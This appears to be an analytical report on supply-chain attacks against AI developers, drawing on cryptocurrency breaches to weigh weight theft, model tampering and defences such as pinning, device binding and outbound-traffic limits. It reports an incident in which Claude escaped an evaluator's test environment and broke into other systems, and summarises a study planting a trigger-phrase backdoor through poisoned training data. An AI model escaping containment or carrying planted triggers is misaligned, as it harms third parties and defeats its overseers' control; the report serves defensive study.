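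Contractors matter because AI developers give them information and access that few cryptocurrency firms give out. An intruder at a firm that supplies training data could learn what a developer is trying to teach its models and change the data before delivery. An evaluation firm tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release, so an intruder there could use the models early or falsify the results.

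Several developers may also use the same evaluator. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that one firm, Irregular, was connected to incidents at all three companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from or through Irregular's test environment and then broke into other organisations' systems. The environment had failed to contain the model, a risk that a supplier of wallet software doesn't pose, and no hacker had used Irregular to gain access.

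### Copying weights takes longer than signing a payment

The hackers who robbed Bybit needed only one signed transaction to empty the wallet within minutes. Someone stealing a model has to transfer very large files out of the developer's network.

Take a model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. It fills two terabytes. The five gigabytes of source code that TeamPCP claimed to have from Mistral are 400 times smaller. The time needed to copy each follows from the speed of the connection:

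| Speed of the outgoing connection | Two terabytes of weights | Five gigabytes of source code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 67 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11 hours |

A developer that limits outgoing traffic from the servers holding its model weights can make stealing them take weeks instead of hours, which gives it a chance to notice the theft. The same limit does little to protect its source code.

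The protection has gaps. The hackers had access to Safe's systems for 17 days before the theft, almost long enough to copy the weights at 10 megabits per second, and to 3CX's for nearly a year. A thief can also shrink the files by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the model would fit in half a terabyte and usually still work, though somewhat worse. Servers that answer customers also have to send data out all day, so a thief can hide the stolen weights in that traffic.

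The Mercor breach suggests that a theft of this size is possible at an unprepared company. If Lapsus$ really obtained four terabytes, and the copying continued throughout the seven days of access, the average speed was about 53 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. But extortionists have reason to exaggerate, and Mercor confirmed only that someone had downloaded data. A data firm's servers also probably have looser transfer limits than the machines where a leading developer keeps its weights.

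A model's size does not protect it from someone who wants to change it. The hackers changed one JavaScript file on Safe's website. An intruder in an AI developer's systems might alter a few lines of training code, or the instructions that a product gives its model before each conversation. A limit on outgoing traffic would not reveal such a change, because it is small and involves data coming in.

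An attacker can compromise a model through its training data alone. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, up to 13 billion weights, on data that included 250 malicious documents. All of them learned to produce gibberish whenever their input contained a certain phrase, and the number of documents needed hardly grew with the size of the model. Gibberish is harmless, and it is harder to make a model misbehave in a subtle way that survives later training and testing. Still, 250 malicious documents would be easy to miss in a data firm's delivery.

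The comparison with cryptocurrency fits altering a product better than stealing a model. As at Bybit, the attacker needs a trusted supplier, a small change and approval from someone who doesn't see the change. Recovery is different, because a developer that discovers a changed model can withdraw it and go back to an earlier copy, although it can't undo what the model did in the meantime.

### How far to trust the comparison

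The cryptocurrency cases may understate the danger to AI developers. The hackers who broke into JumpCloud and Safe were good at deceiving people but often careless about covering their tracks. A larger intelligence service could assign more people, use software flaws that nobody else knows about, and place an employee inside the supplier.

An attacker who wants to steal a model could also wait. Stolen cryptocurrency visibly leaves its owner's account, but a spy who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. All the break-ins at AI developers described so far came to light because the attackers infected thousands of computers at once, tried to sell what they had, or distributed something that users could examine. A quiet, successful operation would have done none of these things, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that none has happened.

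There are also good reasons to think that the cases overstate the danger. Stolen ether is worth money as soon as it arrives, whereas stolen model weights are useful only to someone with the hardware to run them, and they lose value when the developer releases a better model. UNC1069, whose malware ran in OpenAI's signing process, is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. Nobody has reported that it tried to go further into OpenAI's systems. It may not have noticed where its malware was running, or it may have had no use for the access.

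The price that TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code also suggests that criminals have no ready market for such code. The group wanted about $25,000 for what it said was the working code of one of Europe's best-known AI companies. The Bybit theft brought in roughly 60,000 times as much. But the files may have been of little interest, or a known thief may be unable to find honest buyers, so the low price doesn't show what a rival government would pay.

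They do have a market for access to models. The group that attacked Fireworks sells other people's access to AI services, a trade called LLMjacking, in which the victim pays the bill. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) cites a warning from Google and Mandiant that some companies had run up more than $100,000 in unexplained charges in a single day. These thieves need an access key and have no interest in the weights. North Korea might also want a model for its own hacking, since one that finds software flaws as well as Mythos does would be useful for stealing cryptocurrency.

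The argument about motive is the stronger of the two for ordinary criminals and for North Korea as it has behaved so far. They will probably keep taking credentials, customer data and computing time from AI developers, and will take model weights when they come across them. The argument applies much less to states that want the technology itself. The cryptocurrency cases are still useful evidence of how those states could get in, since compromising a developer's laptop or poisoning a package works equally well whatever the intruder wants, but they are poor evidence of how often those states will try or how long they will stay.

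### What threat models and security policies say about suppliers

The best-known public threat model for weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and gives supply-chain attacks their own category, which covers the services and equipment a developer uses, the outside code in its programs, and suppliers that hold its information. JumpCloud, axios and Mercor would each fit one of these.

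RAND also defines five levels of security by the attackers each should withstand. The third is meant to stop about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The fifth is meant to stop a state's top-priority operation, with around a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. The attack on Safe looks like something a small team could do, and it worked against a company trusted with billions of dollars. This is a reason to doubt that firms reach even the third level without trying.

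The RAND report deals with theft, so its security levels don't measure how well a developer could stop someone from changing a model. A company could limit outgoing traffic strictly enough to follow much of its advice and still install a poisoned training library.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable model. The policy covered criminal groups and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but excluded states that single out the company, for example with a new method of attack or a recruited insider. By that standard, Anthropic was supposed to withstand an attack like the one on axios, which was untargeted, but not necessarily one like the attack on Safe, which was aimed at a single customer.

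The company also began limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and explained that the large size of the files helps the defender. In its policy, it asked for equivalent protection wherever a partner hosts the models. If the Mythos incident happened as reported, the outsiders got around these protections by using the model where it was hosted, which a policy on theft doesn't address.

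After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, reviewed its other suppliers more widely and raised its security requirements for all of them. Such requirements work on firms that want a contract. Four months later, a problem came from axios, whose maintainers had no contract with OpenAI and probably didn't know that it used their library in its signing process, so a supplier review would not have covered them. The settings that OpenAI changed after the axios incident did apply to free packages, but only on machines that had received the new settings.

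Cursor's breach started at a supplier, Fireworks, but Cursor acknowledged that it involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Fireworks could expose only what Cursor had given it, which included a key to an archive containing working passwords.

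## Which defences would have broken each chain

Each of these attacks depended on several steps all succeeding, so blocking any one step would have stopped it. It is easy in hindsight to name a control that would have stopped one attack, but a company deciding what to pay for also needs to know which of the other attacks that control would have missed and how the hackers could have got around it.

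### Company devices only

3CX's VPN accepted an employee's stolen login, apparently without checking which computer it came from. A company can add that check by putting a private key in a security chip in every laptop it issues. The VPN then requires each connecting computer to sign a random number with its key, and refuses any that can't. With this check, the stolen login alone would not have let the hackers in. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend accepting logins only from devices the organisation manages and from known network locations.

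This control would not have protected JumpCloud, because the hackers infected a laptop the company had issued. It also would not have stopped the 2025 theft in which a developer used AirDrop to move an infected archive from a personal device to a work computer. In response to that theft, Google Cloud advised companies to block AirDrop and similar tools on work machines. Package maintainers often use their own computers and have no employer to set such rules.

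### Login sessions tied to one device

A session token normally works from any computer. To limit this, a service can have the user's device create a private key in its security chip at login. The service then issues tokens that last only a few minutes, and renews them only if the device uses the key to sign a new random number each time. A thief who copies a token can't renew it, because the key can't be copied from the chip.

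The hackers who breached Safe used the developer's tokens from a machine running Kali Linux, so this control would have blocked the attack as they carried it out. It would also have made the session cookies stolen at Ginco useless within minutes. But hackers who control a laptop can send their requests through it, and its chip will sign the service's challenges. At Safe, this would have worked only while the developer's Mac stayed on and infected. The requests would also have been harder to notice, because they would have come from the developer's usual network address.

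The control might not have covered the tokens at Safe. Some browsers can tie website sessions to a device, but developers often keep cloud credentials in ordinary files for other programs to use. Elastic says it does not know how the Safe developer obtained or stored the tokens.

### Separate rights for changing the live product

At Safe, one developer's everyday session was enough to replace a file on the live website. A company can instead give developers accounts that can't change the product by default. A developer who needs to change it asks for permission, a colleague approves, and the permission expires after an hour or so. This would have stopped the hackers from replacing the JavaScript file on February 19.

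Even if a colleague had to approve the developer's temporary permission to publish, the attackers might have waited for a genuine release and used that permission. It is safer for the colleague to approve a specific set of files. adnanthekhan recommends that Safe build and sign each release in one job, then have a separate job check the signature and publish exactly those files, with a second person's approval.

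At JumpCloud, the same control could have stopped the engineer's account from scheduling jobs on June 22. The job ran four days after JumpCloud revoked the account's access, so an expiry time alone would not have been enough. Phan reports that JumpCloud withdrew access from a large share of its staff and restored only what each person's work required. Developers must now request extra rights for some tasks.

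Temporary credentials can also be too powerful. Google Cloud describes an attack that began in August 2025, when a poisoned version of Nx, a tool for building software, stole a developer's GitHub token. Another hacking group used the token to reach the build pipeline at the developer's company, which could obtain temporary AWS credentials. Those credentials allowed the hackers to create a permanent administrator role. They had full control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours, then copied files and shut down production servers.

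### Limits on what a management agent may run

A JumpCloud customer could have protected its Macs with an allowlist that let only approved programs run, even when the JumpCloud agent started them. SC Media reports that the agent ran a Ruby script. The allowlist might have permitted Ruby, but it should have blocked the unfamiliar backdoor that the script downloaded. Allowlists suit servers better than programmers' laptops, where people often run new programs.

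The agent could also require every command to be signed with the customer's own key, which JumpCloud would never hold. The hackers could still have added commands to JumpCloud's database, but the customers' computers would have ignored them. JumpCloud would have to build this feature. A more ambitious intruder could then try to send customers a new version of the agent without the check.

The simplest limit is to leave the supplier's management agent off the most sensitive machines. An AI developer could manage its laptops through the supplier and use a separate system for the servers that hold its model weights. That means more work for IT staff, but an intruder at the supplier could not send commands directly to those servers.

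### Pinned versions and a waiting period

A project that had pinned an older version of axios would not have downloaded the poisoned one. Pinning to a commit hash is safer than pinning to a version tag because attackers can rewrite tags. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes how attackers did this to a widely used release tool on June 24, 2026.

Projects have to update eventually, but a minimum release age makes them wait first. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, reports that William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight gave attackers a window of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concludes that a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Both samples contain only discovered attacks, so they probably underrepresent slow ones.

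The American cybersecurity agency CISA has given two different waiting times for new package releases. It recommended seven days in its alert on the axios attack, according to Fixed Intel, which reproduces the text. A later CISA alert, *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories*, recommends at least three hours. Three hours would have been just enough for axios 1.14.1, which npm removed after two hours and 54 minutes, but not for Mastra. The first poisoned Mastra packages appeared at about 01:12 and the clean-up finished at 06:57, so a project that waited three hours could still have installed some of them after about 04:12. A one-day wait would have covered both attacks.

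Waiting would have done less against the other attacks. The typo-crypto file apparently went unreported for about a year. A company that held every 3CX update for seven days could have installed the malicious version on March 20, nine days before anyone exposed it. X_TRADER's malicious installer was online for about nine months. Customers could not pin a version of Safe's website, since the browser fetched whatever was on the server.

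The main objection to delaying updates is that it also delays security fixes. In late 2025, attackers began exploiting a flaw in React, a popular JavaScript library, within about 48 hours of its disclosure. Google Cloud recommends installing fixes within 72 hours, which a strict seven-day wait would prevent. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) makes the same objection and is "extremely doubtful" that delays are effective. Vishal Agarwal, a security executive quoted by ReversingLabs, says that patching fast and pinning tightly are "in structural conflict".

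An exemption for security fixes resolves much of this conflict. Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update, but GitHub says it still proposes security updates immediately. Projects can do the same with most package managers, the programs that install packages. Willison (2026) lists seven that added or improved waiting-period settings between September 2025 and February 2026. npm was the last, adding its setting less than two months before the axios attack.

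Malware can still be found if everyone waits to install new releases, because security companies scan packages as soon as they appear. Socket says it flagged Mastra's malicious dependency within six minutes. A delay gives customers time to benefit from those scans, though it works less well against code that scanners can't recognise.

npm has since closed two of the routes used in these attacks. The Hacker News' *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the version released in July no longer runs packages' install scripts unless the user allows it. This would have stopped the axios and Mastra malware from starting. npm is also phasing out access tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, like the one used to publish Mastra's packages. Blocking install scripts does not stop malware that starts when a program loads the library, as it did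 in Mistral's Python package.

### Isolated and reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. With reproducible builds, 3CX could have built each release on two unconnected servers and compared the results. If the hackers had got into only one server, their code would have made the files differ. Isolating the build servers from the office network would also have made them harder to reach with an employee's VPN login.

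If Safe had compared the files on its live website with a clean copy every few minutes, it would have found the hackers' change on February 19, two days before the theft. The check would have needed to run outside the AWS account the hackers were using.

Reproducible builds take work, because build tools often write the time or a folder name into the finished file. Customers of a company that keeps its source code secret can't repeat the build themselves. If an attacker has changed the source code, the company's copy and the rebuilt copy will both contain the malicious change.

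### Why valid signatures and build records were not enough

The X_TRADER installer and the 3CX app both had valid signatures, which showed whose key had signed them but not that the company meant to release their contents. The 3CX hackers also exploited a flaw in how Windows checks signatures. Microsoft had fixed it in 2013, as ESET's *Recovering from a supply-chain attack* notes, but left the stricter check off by default.

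A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code a build service used and which automated process turned that code into the package. In May 2026, the malicious TanStack packages carried valid records, which CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the first documented case of its kind. The records were valid because the attackers ran their own code inside TanStack's real release process.

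SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from a project that sets standards for such records, explains how they did it:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check ran their code with the project's own permissions before any maintainer had accepted it.
2. Their code put altered files into a cache, a store of files that several build jobs shared to save time.
3. When TanStack's release process next ran, it loaded those files. The attackers' code read the process's temporary login token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

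The resulting records correctly named the project, release process and source code branch, so a customer who checked those details would have accepted the malicious packages.

SLSA says that npm's records meet the second of its build security levels. That level requires the build to run on a hosted service that signs the record, but doesn't require the service to isolate builds from one another. The third level requires that isolation and also keeps the signing key out of the build's reach. SLSA argues that this would have blocked the altered cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the argument follows from how the attack worked. Even the third level doesn't check whether the source code is safe, or whether a project lets strangers' code run with its permissions.

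An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have caught the attack within minutes. Both release jobs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failed", because TanStack's own tests found a problem after the packages were out. Attackers could avoid such an alert by letting the tests pass.

The problem recurred after TanStack in August, when attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

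Provenance is still worth checking, because an attacker who steals only a maintainer's account may be unable to produce a provenance record. A customer who required one would have rejected the poisoned axios 1.14.1, which had none.

### A second display of what people approve

Before signing, Bybit's executives could have had someone enter the planned transfer on a separate computer and compare the resulting hash with the one shown on each signing device. The hashes would not have matched. The separate computer must not run code from Safe's website, because that code could make it display the same false information.

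People get tired of comparing strings of characters. Rivas and colleagues suggest adding an internal service that checks each transaction against a fixed policy. But Safe's contracts accept an order from anybody if it has enough signatures, so hackers who had those signatures could bypass a service that runs only on Bybit's computers.

A Safe Guard, a small program attached to the wallet on the blockchain, avoids this weakness. It can block a transaction even when the signatures are valid. A guard that allowed only ordinary transfers to Bybit's own wallets would have rejected the hackers' delegatecall. Ackee's *A Safe native solution to the Bybit hack* says that guards could have prevented the loss but that users often misunderstand them or don't use them. A mistake in a guard could also block legitimate transfers.

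In May 2026, a group of wallet makers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched an open standard meant to end blind signing. Developers write readable descriptions of what their programs' instructions do, reviewers check them, and wallet makers choose which reviewers to trust (Bruikman, 2026, *Clear Signing*). The hackers' program would presumably have had no trusted description, but that would have protected Bybit only if the device had refused to sign without one or the signers had treated its absence as a reason to stop.

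None of this helps a hot wallet that signs automatically. At DMM Bitcoin, checking against a separate copy of the employee's original request might have revealed that the amount and destination had changed, but nobody has said what DMM's staff saw.

### Limits on outbound data

A build server usually needs to contact only a few addresses, such as a package registry and the company's code repository. If a firewall blocks everything else, a poisoned axios package can't download its backdoor from the hackers' server. The same rule is much harder to apply to laptops, whose users often visit new websites.

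Hackers can also use addresses that the firewall allows. The 3CX app found its instructions on GitHub, and the X_TRADER malware used Trading Technologies' own website. The Nx malware uploaded the stolen token to a public GitHub page, and a build server that uses GitHub could normally reach that page.

Limits on how much data can leave a company's network protect large files such as model weights, but they would not have stopped the theft from Bybit, which needed only a short signed transaction. They also don't cover data stored elsewhere, so a company's firewall can't detect someone copying its source code directly from GitHub's servers.

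### The controls and the cases

The table assumes that the relevant company had the control in place and working. "Partly" means that the hackers had a realistic way around the control or that it covered only some of the machines.

| Control | 3CX | JumpCloud | Safe and Bybit | axios and Mastra | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company devices only | Yes, at the VPN login | No | No | No | No |
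| Sessions tied to a device | No, the hackers had the password | Unclear | Partly, when they used stolen tokens | Partly, at the maintainers' accounts | No |
| Separate production rights | Partly, at the build servers | Probably, when they scheduled the job | Probably, when they replaced the file | Partly, if a second maintainer must approve releases | Partly |
| Limits on the management agent | No | Yes, on customers' computers | No | No | No |
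| Pinning and a seven-day wait | No, the malware stayed hidden for 16 days | No | No | Yes, before installation | Yes, before installation |
| Isolated and reproducible builds | Yes, before release | No | Yes, if Safe also checked the live site | Partly, if customers rebuilt the packages | Yes, at the shared cache |
| Second display or enforced policy | No | No | Yes, at or after signing | No | No |
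| Limits on outbound data | Partly | Partly | No | Yes on build servers, partly on laptops | Partly |

No single defence in the table stops every attack. Pinning package versions and waiting before installing new releases take little effort and work well against poisoned packages, but they do nothing about an intruder at JumpCloud or Safe. Separate production rights could have helped in all five attacks, though the hackers might have got around them by waiting for an approved change.

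### Fewer suppliers, in-house tools and questionnaires

A company can use fewer suppliers, but it then depends more on each one. Dfns says that every company using Safe was at risk and that Bybit just had the largest reserves. Dfns competes with Safe, so it has an interest in saying this, but the altered file did reach everyone who used the website. A supplier with many valuable customers is also a more attractive target.

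Replacing suppliers with in-house tools removes some of this shared risk, but the firm loses the testing done by a supplier's other users and, often, the supplier's larger security team. In the Binance theft, the hackers used the exchange's own internal tools and signing service.

Security questionnaires for suppliers would have caught little, because the suppliers could have given good answers to common questions. Safe required MFA every 12 hours, and Mastra required it for its maintainers. TanStack's maintainers all used two-factor authentication, and the project had already replaced permanent publishing tokens with temporary ones. 3CX would not have sent Trading Technologies a questionnaire at all, because 3CX was not a customer.

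It is more useful to ask whether one employee's ordinary login can change what customers receive. At Safe and JumpCloud, it could. A supplier may not know whether this is possible until somebody tests it.

### What the victims changed

After the attack, 3CX announced a seven-part plan. The company would rebuild its network, starting with an isolated build environment, and hire outside specialists to monitor the network around the clock. It also promised a formal procedure for handling alerts, which it had lacked when it dismissed SentinelOne's warning. It was still only "evaluating" ways to check that nobody had modified its software. In the plan, 3CX mentioned stricter access rules but not personal computers, where the break-in began. It said some steps were complete and others in progress, but gave no test results.

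Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced its credentials, according to CoinGape's *Safe confirms full infrastructure reset after February Bybit hack*. Five days after the theft, Safe began signing records of its releases. But adnanthekhan found that its release jobs still used a shared cache. An attacker could have used that cache to sign a record for a clean build and then upload different files.

In November 2025, Safe added a tool that translates transactions into readable form, simulates them and warns about unknown addresses (Safe, 2025). Key holders can also share a list of approved addresses. These features address the confusion that Bybit's signers faced, but an altered website could falsify anything shown only on the page. In Safe's later Safenet system, independent operators check transactions before the wallet carries them out. Wyde reports that Safenet launched 48 hours after hackers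 used blind signing to steal $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform.

Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) reports nine security audits within a month and more than 50 new measures. Bybit adopted special key-storage hardware and a method that splits the signing calculation among several machines. These mainly protect keys, which the hackers had not needed to steal. Bybit also now requires security experts to supervise the whole approval process, which addresses the problem more directly, as long as the experts have their own way to read the transaction.

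Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, ran the malicious TanStack code on May 11, 2026. It replaced the credentials it thought the attackers had stolen, but missed one. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an attacker began using that credential on May 14 and copied all of the company's code repositories. The attacker demanded a ransom the next day, and Grafana refused to pay.

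Grafana now uses a service that gives programs short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. If the missed credential had expired within an hour, it would have been useless three days later. The company has also started moving its archived repositories into a separate GitHub organisation where automatic jobs can't run. During the clean-up, Grafana froze non-critical code changes for more than a week, reviewed 280 connected applications and scanned 1,200 repositories.

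There is little public evidence that these reforms work. The clearest is that Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's server now rejects signatures that don't match the transaction. Mandiant checked Grafana's logs and found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users. That supports Grafana's account of the damage but doesn't test the new defences.

### What an AI developer can do alone

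An AI developer needs no supplier's help to require company devices, separate production rights from everyday accounts, delay installing new packages, restrict its servers' outbound traffic, or add a second check before releasing a model or product. But tying sessions to devices requires support from its identity provider and cloud services.

A device-management agent can require commands signed by the customer only if its supplier cooperates. Suppliers also control how well they isolate their builds and who can change their products. A large AI developer can write these requirements into its contracts with suppliers, but it would do better to offer volunteer package maintainers money or engineers.

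Developers can also rebuild important open-source packages from the public source code on their own isolated machines. According to SLSA, a tampered cache like TanStack's does not affect an independent rebuild. Rebuilding takes time and computing power, and it doesn't help if the source code itself is malicious.

Current official guidance covers packages in some detail. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* advises organisations to monitor their code repositories and automated build systems for signs of compromise. Fixed Intel's copy also advises turning off install scripts and watching for unusual outbound connections. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), has published advice on choosing, integrating and monitoring packages. Developers can use SLSA's levels to set specific requirements for a supplier's build service.

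Some of these methods carry over poorly from programs to models. A developer can rebuild a small library in minutes and compare the files. Retraining a large model would cost far too much for a routine check and would probably not produce identical weights. The developer can still record fingerprints of the training code, the data and the finished weights to detect later changes to any of them. Those fingerprints would not reveal malicious data that was already present when they were recorded.
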